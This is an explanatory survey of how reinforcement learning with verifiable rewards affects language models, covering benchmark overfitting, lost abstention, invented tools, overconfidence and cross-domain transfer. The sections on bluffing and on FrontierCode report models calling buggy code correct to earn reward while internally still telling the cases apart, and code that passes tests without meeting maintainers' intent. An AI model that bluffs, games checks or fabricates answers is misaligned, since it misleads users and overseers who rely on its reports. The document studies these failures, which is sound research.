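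Even a clear trend in the percentage-point gap between test scores and approval rates would be hard to interpret. Suppose maintainers always approve half of the changes that pass the tests. When the test score rises from 40% to 70%, the approval rate rises from 20% to 35%, so the gap grows from 20 points to 35 even though the quality of passing code hasn't changed.

An earlier and smaller METR study, *Research Update* (2025), had similar findings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the issues, but METR read a subset of the changes and concluded that test scores overestimate ability. The human solutions averaged more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. *Are LLMs not getting better*, a commentary on the later study, highlights that the models' time horizon falls from 50 minutes to 8 when the standard is a maintainer's approval.

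The closest follow-up is *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), from Cognition, a company that makes a coding agent. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for their own projects and defined what they would accept. Programs check whatever can be tested automatically, and a judge model assesses qualities such as readability. A change that fails any essential requirement scores zero. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

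In one example, maintainers wanted every warning message to go through a new function. Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the rest. The program printed the same text either way, so a test of its output would pass, but a later change to the function would have affected only the first line of that warning.

FrontierCode doesn't replicate METR's study, because maintainers set the criteria in advance and didn't read each model's code. The low headline scores also depend on the choice of tasks. Together, the three scores imply that Opus 4.8 averaged about 87% on the easiest 50 tasks, so it could often meet maintainers' standards on simpler tasks.

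A maintainer's approval of AI-written code is a weaker test than it sounds. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,105 fixes that coding agents proposed to make software run faster. Since May 2025, projects have accepted between 53% and 69% of them each month. Maintainers mostly decided quickly and without giving a reason, and one project owner merged a fix four minutes after opening it. When the researchers ran some of the rejected fixes, most of the claimed improvements failed.

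### Training on tasks that resemble benchmarks

A benchmark score can also rise faster than general ability without leaked answers, if developers train on tasks that resemble the benchmark. In *2025 LLM Year in Review* (December 2025), Karpathy wrote that "training on the test set is a new art form." He argued that this is hard to avoid because a program can check the answers in almost any benchmark, so developers can easily build similar tasks for RLVR.

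Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suspects that much of this is inadvertent. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, he described teams that take ideas for training tasks from the evaluations because they want good results on release day. He said this practice could explain a lot if models also generalise poorly.

Such training has a larger effect on a small benchmark. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had time horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. Solving one or two more could noticeably raise a model's horizon. A researcher on METR's original study replied that the limited number and variety of tasks was, in his view, one of the main reasons people overrate the measure.

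But developers also have a good commercial reason to train on these tasks, since customers want help with software engineering and security. *How to game the METR plot* accepts that developers probably aren't trying to raise the METR score itself. If they train on work that people need, a high score on similar work reflects a useful skill, even if it is a poor guide to other skills.

This reply is convincing for repairing real software, but weaker for competition mathematics and for the puzzles and games that many developers use as training tasks. The AI researcher Ross Taylor told Interconnects that people are generally building the wrong kinds of training environments because they don't start from the new abilities they want a model to have.

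Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster improvement on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check. We would expect this pattern if developers had trained for the benchmarks, but also if they had concentrated on the work their customers value most. Distinguishing between these explanations would require checking whether models improve as much on customers' own tasks as on the benchmarks.

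### How to tell a narrow skill from a broad one

New problems of a familiar kind can expose contamination, because the model can't have seen them. Each year's AIME can do this until its problems enter training data. Its difficulty changes from year to year, so a lower score is weak evidence of contamination unless similar models drop less. Cognition does not plan to publish FrontierCode's tasks, to keep them out of training data. But new problems can't show whether a model has overfitted to the types of check a benchmark uses. A model that had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types would do just as well on new prompts that used them, which is why IFBench needed new types as well as new prompts.

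Altering a known problem makes it easier to keep the difficulty the same. Pyatkin and colleagues mention GSM-Symbolic, which uses templates to produce variants of the GSM8K word problems. If a model solves the original but not an equally hard variant, it has probably memorised the answer or fitted the details of the original. The stricter check on the train puzzles worked the same way, by renaming the trains. The researcher has to make sure the variant is equally hard, because even a simple change can affect difficulty. For example, explaining something in five sentences can be harder than explaining it in 30.

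Human review can find faults that no existing check covers, but it is slow and inconsistent. FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours creating and revising each task, including its grading criteria. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human-written changes that their projects had previously accepted, so reviewing only AI-written changes would have made the models look much worse than they were.

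To show that RLVR caused a narrow skill, researchers also have to test the same model before and after the training. Pyatkin and colleagues ran this test for instruction following. METR compared finished models, so it couldn't determine how much of the 24-point gap came from RLVR.

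## What happens to abilities that earn no reward

Training can weaken abilities that the reward doesn't measure. One is abstention, which means declining to answer, or saying that a task can't be done, when that is the right response. A verifier that compares the final answer with a reference gives "I don't know" a score of zero, the same as a wrong answer. Models trained this way tend to answer more often, including when they have no good answer.

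### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, guessing earns 0.1 on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students who guess on hard exam questions. They argue that models keep producing plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations, because training and most benchmarks reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

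The same thing happens inside a single training step, where the update either favours guessing or does nothing. Suppose that four of eight attempts are guesses, the other four are "I don't know", and one guess is right. The right guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven attempts get −0.38 each, so the four guesses average +0.38, against −0.38 for "I don't know". If all four guesses are wrong, which happens 66% of the time, every reward is zero and there is no update.

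A penalty for errors changes this. Let a correct answer score 1, "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer −λ. A model that is right with probability p earns, on average,

p − λ(1 − p)

by answering. This is below zero, so abstention pays, when

p < λ / (1 + λ).

With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 50%, and guessing on the 10% question earns −0.8 on average. Any penalty above one ninth of a point makes abstaining the better choice on that question. A penalty of 3 gives a threshold of 75%, the example used in United Nations University's *Why AI Keeps Making Up Facts*. A talk by one of the paper's co-authors, also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposes setting the penalty to match the confidence the situation requires.

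The usual reward also doesn't depend on how confident the model is. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that it penalizes a confident error no more than a hesitant one. Li and Ng (2025) prove in *The Hallucination Dilemma* that a model gets no corrective update on a question if it always gives the same wrong answer.

### How training on one task changes another

These incentives would matter less if a model learned each task separately. But all tasks use the same adjustable numbers, θ, so an update on one problem can change the model's responses to others. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, work this out for a model that chooses between two verdicts. If xⱼ is the log-odds of one verdict on problem j, a training step changes it by approximately

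Δxⱼ ≈ η Σ Pᵢ ⟨∇xᵢ, ∇xⱼ⟩, with the sum over the problems i in the batch.

Here η is the learning rate and Pᵢ is how strongly the rewards on problem i favour that verdict. The inner product ⟨∇xᵢ, ∇xⱼ⟩ measures how much a change in θ that makes the verdict more likely on problem i also makes it more likely on problem j. If it is zero, training on i does not affect the verdict on j. Rewarding the verdict on i makes it more likely on j when the inner product is positive, even if the verdict is wrong there.

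In one experiment, a coding model with 3 billion parameters had to judge whether Python functions were correct. Before reinforcement learning, it recognized 80% of the correct functions as correct. Researchers then trained it only on functions with bugs, and after 30 steps it no longer recognized any of the correct ones.

Abstention can become rarer in a similar way. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They then gave the models questions with no answer and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. All four models declined to answer less often than before the training on all three sets of such questions. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate on one set of word problems fell from 30% to 8%. Another set had factual questions, so the change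 was not limited to mathematics.

In one example, the researchers removed key information from a problem about a row of consecutive numbers with one erased. The trained model assumed the row originally had 18 numbers and confidently answered 37.

Because Shi and colleagues tested the same models before and after training, their results are good evidence that the training caused the drop. However, the models had rarely declined to answer even before training. The researchers also counted only the exact phrase "I don't know", so a model that explained in other words why a problem had no solution would have counted as failing.

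### Inventing missing tools

Agents need the related ability to recognise when they lack the tool for a job. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this ability built from 296 tools. The user asks for something that requires a tool. In one version, the model has no tools, and in the other, it has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response is to say that the request can't be met. A judge model counts how often the tested model makes up a tool or misuses the irrelevant one.

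Two GRPO runs trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tool-use tasks. One required the model to write out its reasoning before using a tool, and the other had it use tools directly. The runs were otherwise identical.

| Version of the model | Invents a tool when it has none | Fails when it has an irrelevant tool | Reward on tool-use tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
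| Trained to reason first | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase in invented tools is more closely associated with reasoning than with reinforcement learning in general. Their comparison supports this, but the run without reasoning also learned much less. Its reward rose by 0.06, against 0.23 for the run with reasoning. The rate of inventing tools rose eight times as much in the reasoning run, but about twice as much per unit of reward gained. Comparing the two runs at equal reward would separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of learning more.

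Training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also raised both failure rates, although it involved no tools. Becoming used to calling tools therefore doesn't fully explain the problem. The researchers compared the model's internal activations before and after the mathematics training and found little change on mathematics problems but considerably more on tool requests. This is consistent with the training affecting tool use through shared parameters, but it doesn't show that the changed activations caused the failures.

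Reasoning can have this effect without any further training. Qwen3 models have a reasoning mode that users can turn on or off. In the 8-billion-parameter version, turning it on raised the failure rate from 36.2% to 56.8% when the model was given an irrelevant tool. With no tools, the rate rose only from 4.1% to 5.4%, about four more failures in 296. These models invented tools far less often than the trained Qwen2.5 model, so reasoning doesn't always produce rates near 90%.

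Standard tests would not have revealed the problem. After the reasoning run, the model's score on IFEval, which tests checkable instructions, fell only from 62.4 to 59.8, and its score on a test with more complex instructions fell from 60.8 to 59.4. Its score on a test of tool use rose from 13.6 to 23.5, even though it had become much worse at detecting when it didn't have the tools. Telling it not to use tools it hadn't been given lowered the rate at which it invented them only from 90.2% to 87.5%.

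### More answers to factual questions

Tu and colleagues examined what happens to abstention on factual questions. They counted the questions each model left unanswered and compared the models' accuracy on the questions they had all attempted. They also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

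| Model | Main difference in training | Questions not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | General-purpose model | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | General-purpose model | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Supervised training on reasoning | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
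| RL-Reasoning-32B | Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |

DeepSeek-R1 attempted many more questions than DeepSeek-V3, but it was also more accurate and better calibrated. Its accuracy was modest on the questions that only R1 attempted, so the size of its advantage depends on whether those questions are counted.

In the Qwen comparison, abstention almost disappeared and accuracy did not improve. RL-Reasoning-32B attempted 2,429 more questions than the general-purpose model. If it got a tenth of those right, it would have given about 243 more correct answers and 2,186 more wrong ones. Its score would be higher on a benchmark that counts only correct answers.

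Supervised training on worked reasoning reduced abstention almost as much as reinforcement learning did. This held for models with 14 billion parameters too, and both kinds of training lowered their accuracy by about two points and worsened their calibration. Models can therefore learn to abstain less even without being rewarded for correct answers. Worked solutions usually end in an answer, so a model that imitates them may learn to always give one.

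The finished models compared here differ in more than one stage of training. "Not attempted" also covers responses from which the evaluators could extract no answer, so part of the fall may reflect better formatting. Tu and colleagues say that such drawbacks are neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR.

Li and Ng also compared finished models in six groups and found that those trained for reasoning hallucinated more on three benchmarks. They then inspected 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and DeepSeek-R1 did not, and traced most of R1's errors to wrong reasoning steps. Because R1 got all of these questions wrong, the sample can show how it fails but not how often it does worse than V3.

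### Confidence after training

Training can worsen a model's calibration. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), GRPO training on mathematics raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A measure of its overconfidence on AIME 2024 rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though its accuracy improved.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports that GRPO improved accuracy more than supervised training did but left models overconfident, while supervised training gave much better calibration. It attributes the overconfidence to the base model, which already gave nearly all its decisions high confidence, so RLVR had few cautious attempts to reinforce. In the Qwen comparison by Tu and colleagues, however, supervised training made calibration worse, so its effect must depend on what the examples teach.

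Part of the problem may come from GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), models trained with GRPO to forecast the probability of yes-or-no outcomes gave the highest available probability to anything more likely than not and the lowest to everything else. Models trained with PPO, or with a version of GRPO that skips the division, made well-calibrated forecasts. The results were similar when Qwen3-4B forecast the outcomes of real gene experiments.

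Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, a model's forecasts vary slightly around 0.7, and the reward is the negative of the squared error. When the event happens, slightly higher forecasts earn a little more reward. When it doesn't, slightly lower forecasts earn a lot more. Over many events the two effects cancel, and the forecasts stay near 0.7. Dividing by the rewards' standard deviation makes the two effects the same size. The 70% of cases that push forecasts up then outweigh the 30% that push them down, so the forecasts keep rising.

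Dropping the division fixes this only if the reward scores the forecast. If the reward scores only the final answer, the model still has no incentive to report its confidence accurately.

### Following instructions during long reasoning

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, a set of 420 mathematics problems with added requirements such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Qwen3-14B, the best of the 23 reasoning models tested, met all the requirements on only 50.7% of the problems.

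To find out whether training caused this, the researchers trained four base models on mathematics in several ways. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, the model whose score fell most.

| Training | Met every requirement | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Supervised training on long solutions | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| The same, followed by RLVR | 7.6% | 32.8% |
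| RLVR alone | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| RLVR alone, with a small reward for marking off the reasoning | 14.5% | 24.8% |

RLVR alone did less damage than supervised training, and adding it after supervised training made almost no difference. The other three models followed few instructions to begin with, and RLVR alone lowered their scores by two points or less, at most eight of 420 problems.

The length of the reasoning seems to affect instruction-following more than the reward does. Fu and colleagues took a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and ran RLVR with different limits on response length. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, the share of problems on which it followed every instruction rose from 17.1% to 19.1%. With a limit of about 8,000, it fell to 14.3%, while the mathematics score was 11 points higher than with the short limit. They suspect that a long chain of reasoning puts too much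 text between the instruction and the answer. Qwen3-32B could follow many of the instructions it had missed when they were repeated at the end of its reasoning, which raised its instruction-following score from 43.8% to 59.3%. However, it solved fewer of the mathematics problems.

Other results are more favourable. In *Beyond the Trade-off*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct supervised training in reasoning, and its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell only from 73.9 to 72.3. The training included examples of following instructions, which may have limited the loss. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for meeting requirements as well as for solving mathematics and science problems. Its IFEval score rose to 83.9, and its average on six tests of reasoning and knowledge rose from 34.9 to 35.3. On FollowBench, another test of following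 instructions, the model recovered only part of what it had lost during supervised training.

Yin and colleagues also found only small losses in instruction following. They measured 62.4 on IFEval for the same starting model that scored 73.9 here, so how researchers run the test affects the score more than the drops either group found. Pyatkin and colleagues had shown that RLVR can greatly improve instruction following when the reward includes it. These results suggest that the loss is usually small and that developers can avoid it.

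### When a model learns to bluff

Sometimes a verifier can confirm one answer but not its opposite. A test can prove that a program has a bug, but no number of passed tests can prove that it has none. If the reward depends on tests, a model will therefore earn it for calling a buggy program correct whenever the tests miss the bug. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a bluff and predict when training will encourage it.

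Suppose a bluff always pays b. The honest alternative is to say that the program has a bug and give an input on which it fails. This pays r if the input works, which happens with probability p, and nothing otherwise. The honest answer earns pr on average, so it should survive training when

pr / b > 1.

The abstention threshold is a special case. Adding λ to every score leaves the advantages unchanged, so "I don't know" always scores λ and a correct answer scores 1 + λ. The condition for answering becomes p(1 + λ)/λ > 1, or p > λ/(1 + λ). In ordinary RLVR λ is zero, so answering has the higher expected score whenever p > 0.

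They tested the prediction in seven conditions, using logic puzzles, two coding models and a model that could abstain on school mathematics. In each, they measured p before reinforcement learning and then trained models with payoffs on both sides of the threshold. They counted a run as collapsed if the model gave the honest answer in at most 20% of the cases where that answer was right. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed, but most runs well below 1 did.

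Some runs with a ratio just below 1 recovered, because training raised the model's success rate. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race between the model improving at honest answers and ceasing to produce them. To test the idea, they compared a reward that checked each honest answer with a lottery that gave reward at random at the same average rate. In one logic task with a ratio of 0.95, all four models trained with the checker ended 68% to 85% honest, and all four trained with the lottery collapsed.

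Before the runs finished on a harder logic task with a ratio of 0.92, they recorded a forecast that each of three models trained with the checker had a 4% to 13% chance of recovering. They also predicted that these models would still end up more honest than the lottery models, which would all collapse. None of the three recovered fully, but they ended 20% to 47% honest, compared with 0.2% or less for the lottery models. The simple threshold also predicts that none would recover, so the better evidence for the race is that the checked models stayed well above the lottery models.

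In the coding task, learning to call correct programs "correct" makes the model more likely to bluff by giving buggy programs the same verdict. As a result, runs slightly above the threshold became almost completely dishonest before they started to recover. Too large a reward for finding bugs also did harm. At a ratio of 3, both coding models called only about half of the correct programs correct.

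In the abstention runs, training mostly taught the model a general habit of answering or declining, so the threshold doesn't apply neatly to individual questions. Before training, the model was right on 70% of the problems it answered, which puts the critical penalty at 2.34 points. With a penalty four times as large, it declined at least 99% of held-out problems, including every one that it had previously solved in all eight attempts. With a quarter of the critical penalty, it answered nearly everything, including most of the problems on which abstaining would have earned more reward.

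The bluffing models apparently still represented the difference between the two kinds of puzzle, even though they had stopped reporting it. Before reinforcement learning on one logic task, the researchers trained a simple classifier to read the right verdict from the model's internal activations. The same classifier could still separate the two kinds of puzzle after the model's honesty had collapsed.

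All the models had fewer than 4 billion parameters, and most of the ratios that bound the thresholds come from a single run. The researchers also deliberately rewarded bluffs, so the experiments show how a reward can teach bluffing but not how often ordinary training sets contain such rewards.

### Which declines come from RLVR

The evidence that RLVR causes a decline is strongest for abstention. Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the models for declining to answer them. Three of the four models regained the ability to abstain, which suggests that the decline comes from the missing reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. *Abstain-R1* (2026) and *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) develop this approach further. Supervised training on reasoning can produce the same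 decline, so a finished model that rarely abstains may have lost the ability at either stage.

Long reasoning is more likely than RLVR to be the main cause of invented tools and ignored instructions, since both problems also appear after supervised training and vary with how much a model reasons. RLVR contributes indirectly when it rewards longer reasoning. The causes of overconfidence include a reward that ignores confidence and GRPO's division by the standard deviation. DeepSeek-R1's better calibration shows that overconfidence doesn't always get worse.

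It is much less certain which of these declines remain in the frontier models of late 2026. The training experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the strongest model in the comparison by Tu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1, dates from January 2025. Yin and colleagues mention OpenAI's o3, also from 2025, as a case where hallucination increased along with reasoning. Developers have since had time to change their rewards, but most benchmark scores can't show whether any changes worked, because they count wrong answers and "I don't know" both as failures. Finding out would require separate counts of correct answers, errors and abstentions, preferably for the same model before and after RLVR.

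## How far gains carry over to other kinds of task

Training on one kind of task can also improve a model at others. Researchers call this transfer. The less gains transfer to tasks such as writing and conversation, the more uneven a model trained only on checkable tasks becomes. With no transfer, it would improve only where its developers had built verifiers. In experiments with small models, gains spread widely among mathematics, science and programming, but much less to logic puzzles, tool use and conversation.

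### Mathematics training and chat training

Most comparisons of RLVR with human-feedback training change both the prompts and the reward at once. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied them separately in *Where and What to Reward?*. In each run, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained 4-billion-parameter model, on 5,000 prompts. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, web questions mostly about science and engineering, or ordinary chat requests. The reward came either from a verifier or from a reward model that never saw a reference answer. The rest of the training was almost identical.

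| Training prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 |
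| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

All six trained models did about equally well in mathematics and programming, but their chat scores ranged from 29.9 to 61.2. Chat training almost matched mathematics training with a verifier on MATH-500, and fell behind only on the harder AIME problems (11.7 against 14.3).

This asymmetry probably arises because reward models usually give higher scores to responses with sound reasoning and correct answers, so training on those scores also favours correctness, whereas verifiers ignore most of the other qualities that reward models score. For example, a verifier gives a clear explanation and a muddled one the same reward if they reach the same answer.

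The training prompts matter because they determine how much the responses can differ. Replacing the verifier with the reward model raised the chat score by only 4.4 points when training used mathematics problems, but by 12.7 when it used web questions, where explanations can vary more in quality. Training with a verifier on more questions did not make up the difference. General-Reasoner-4B, an earlier model trained this way on 46 times as many web questions, scored 30.3 on the chat test.

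Much of the apparent transfer may come from the base model learning how to respond to requests. After one pass through the mathematics problems, the model scored 7.3 on HumanEval, far below the base model, but after five passes it scored 81.1. It can't have forgotten how to program and then relearned it from mathematics problems. Yin and colleagues attribute such early scores mostly to how quickly each model learned the response format.

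In a repeat of the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which already followed instructions, mathematics training raised the HumanEval score only from 54.9 to 56.7 and the chat score from 20.8 to 23.3. Chat training raised the chat score to 35.1. Chat training therefore kept its advantage on chat, but the broad benefit of mathematics training almost disappeared. Llama is also a different and smaller model than the one in the original experiment, so its existing ability to follow instructions may not be the only reason.

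The gains in mathematics are stronger evidence of transfer from chat than the gains in programming, because only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics, while about 24% concerned technology and computing. On MATH-500, the gains came almost entirely from fewer reasoning errors, since badly formatted answers were rare even before training.

The chat scores depend heavily on the judge. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced the original judge model, the chat score fell from 61.2 to 21.9 for chat training and from 29.9 to 8.9 for mathematics training, though the order stayed the same. All the training used responses of at most about 3,000 tokens, so these results may not hold for models that reason at length or work as agents.

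### Rewards compared with worked solutions

Developers can also teach a model mathematics by having it imitate worked solutions. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 reasoning models to see whether the training method affects transfer. They grouped their tests into mathematics, other reasoning (such as programming, science and planning) and tasks that need little reasoning (such as following instructions or answering questions about a passage). They measured transfer by dividing a model's relative gain on the other tasks by its relative gain in mathematics.

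One study concluded that most of the models that had succeeded in mathematics failed to transfer their gains. Its detailed results for 15 models are more mixed. Fourteen improved on other reasoning tasks, but ten got worse on tasks that need little reasoning. All nine models trained on worked solutions got worse on these tasks, while five of the six trained by reinforcement learning improved.

All six reinforcement-learning models began as base models, which had a lot of room to improve at answering questions. Seven of the other nine began as models that could already follow instructions, so they had more existing ability that further training could damage.

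Huan and colleagues removed this difference in a controlled experiment. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate correct solutions that a larger model had written with long reasoning. Another learned by GRPO, with a reward for correct answers.

| Test | Base model | Worked solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
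| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The copy of the model trained with reinforcement learning and the copy trained by imitation both improved greatly in mathematics, science and planning. The large difference was in instruction following, which reinforcement learning left almost unchanged and imitation lowered by 27 points.

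Some of these losses may be failures to answer in the expected form. HaluEval asks yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would score about 50%, and a score of 2.3% suggests that the evaluation program could not read most of the answers. In one example, the researchers asked for a resignation email, and the imitating model filled its response with words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", as if it were working on a mathematics problem. It may still have been able to write the email, but the style of response it had learned interfered.

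Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, built a test of narrower skills: calculation, listing cases, simulating a process, recalling facts and finding errors. Models trained by imitation had uneven skills. One 4-billion-parameter model became about three times as good as its base at finding errors, but worse at listing cases and simulation. Reinforcement learning produced more even skills, although gains from neither method transferred well from mathematics to tasks that need little reasoning. This support is only partly independent, because Huan and colleagues had trained the 14-billion-parameter models used in the study.

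Imitation may have transferred badly in the controlled experiment partly because it had less data. The imitating copy learned from about 47,000 solutions, while the copy trained with reinforcement learning made about 1.1 million attempts (140 training steps with 512 problems each and 16 attempts per problem). *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) tests whether this difference matters. Supervised training transferred much better when given as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had used, and the two methods were comparable when the total number of attempts was matched. If this holds generally, part of the advantage of reinforcement learning is that it generates its own large and varied training set.

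Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that imitation first lowered performance in other domains and then raised it as training continued. A test after a short run could therefore make a temporary dip look like lasting damage. Imitating good solutions helped, but poor ones did harm. Safety, however, got worse even when reasoning improved. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which imitation with varied prompts transferred better than reinforcement learning.

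### Domains that need direct training

Reinforcement learning hardly improves some abilities unless the model is trained on them directly. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on six domains, with 3,000 problems from each. Training on other domains improved the models' performance in mathematics, programming and science. Their performance on logic puzzles, predicting a program's output and answering questions about tables improved mainly with direct training.

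The clearest example is the zebra puzzle, in which a solver uses clues to work out details such as who lives in which house. Four models that other teams had trained mostly on mathematics, two of them with 32 billion parameters, scored between 0.5 and 1.2 out of 100. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter models that Cheng and colleagues trained on all six domains scored 39.4 and 45.2.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with Qwen3-4B-Base in *When Domains Interact*. Training on mathematics, science, logic or general puzzles raised the model's MATH-500 score by 18 to 26 points. Its score on a logic test rose from about 21% to 98% after training on logic, but only to between 26% and 33% after training on the other three domains.

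The starting scores suggest that much of the transfer to mathematics again came from learning to format answers. The base model began at about 40% on MATH-500, though Yin and colleagues had measured 71.6% for the same model under different conditions. It began at about 10% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Almost any training that teaches such a model to give a readable final answer will raise its scores.

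Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *To Mix or To Merge*. They first fine-tuned the same base model on 14 million examples, so it could already answer questions properly before they trained separate copies by reinforcement learning. Reasoning gains still carried over. Science training raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics test, from 56.0 to 64.7, and instruction-following training raised it to 67.8. Mathematics training raised the score on GPQA, a science test, from 42.7 to 58.5, while science training raised it to 53.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that the science tests depend more on reasoning and calculation than on scientific knowledge.

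Models that learned to reason better, however, did not get better at choosing and calling tools. Practising tool use directly raised the score from 50.1 to 59.1, while training on any of the other four domains left it between 49.6 and 50.6. Reasoning training also changed instruction following by less than two points on IFEval, compared with a gain of 11 from direct training.

Transfer can also depend on how hard the training problems are. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on harder mathematics problems instead of problems of mixed difficulty, its score was 5.9 points higher on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, a test of simple programming. On a harder programming test, the scores differed by only 0.4 points. A developer who selected problems only for their effect on competition mathematics could make the model worse at simple programming without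 noticing.

### Why some gains carry over

One proposed explanation for the better retention is that reinforcement learning changes a model's behaviour less than imitating a teacher does, because it relies on responses the model already produces. This reliance makes it hard for RLVR to add new methods, but it may also protect abilities outside the training tasks.

Huan and colleagues tested this by measuring how far each model's token probabilities had moved from the base model's. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. On instruction-following prompts, the divergence was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after imitation of short solutions. On MATH-500, the figures were 0.084 and 0.372.

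Bai and colleagues found that both methods changed about 98% of the parameters, by almost the same total amount, so "moving less" describes what the models write, not how much their weights change. Moving less explains why a model keeps its old abilities, but it gives no obvious reason for a model to become better at science after training on mathematics.

Gains on other kinds of task could come from general habits, such as breaking a problem into parts, considering each case, checking intermediate results and going back after a mistake. Pang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Curriculum*, had a model count these four habits in responses from different domains. Training on mathematics first and then on all domains together generally made the habits more common than training on all domains from the start.

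But the habits alone do not produce the gains, possibly because a model can learn to check its work without learning how to check a particular kind of work. Almost every response divided the problem into parts, regardless of training. In some domains, models that skipped the mathematics stage of reinforcement learning checked their work or backtracked about as often as the others but still scored lower. After the mathematics stage alone, performance in programming and in predicting program outputs had fallen, and performance on logic puzzles was near zero.

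Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining determines which skills a model can improve by training on other tasks. Web text contains a great deal of mathematics, programming and science, so the model already has abilities in these subjects that almost any reasoning practice can bring out. Web text contains fewer logic puzzles, so the model has to learn more of that skill during reinforcement learning. Their pass@k results fit this account. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with the trained one at 64 attempts, but on zebra puzzles the trained models solved problems that their base models still could not.

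This explanation is plausible but untested, because isolating the effect would require models pretrained on different amounts of each subject. Test difficulty could instead explain the pattern. Within mathematics, easy tests benefited more from training in other domains than AIME did, even though pretraining presumably covered the subject as a whole. The tests with the lowest starting scores gained least from training in other domains, so some "unfamiliar" domains may just have had harder tests.

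### Training on several domains

If gains do not carry over, the obvious remedy is to train on every domain that matters. Developers can mix the domains in one run, train on them one after another, or train a separate expert model for each and combine the models.

Training one model on several domains at once usually works well. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a model trained on all six domains matched or beat models trained on a single domain in most of them, although it trained on six times as many problems as each of those models. Wang and colleagues found that mixed training performed about as well as training five experts and merging their weights, in 64% of the computing time.

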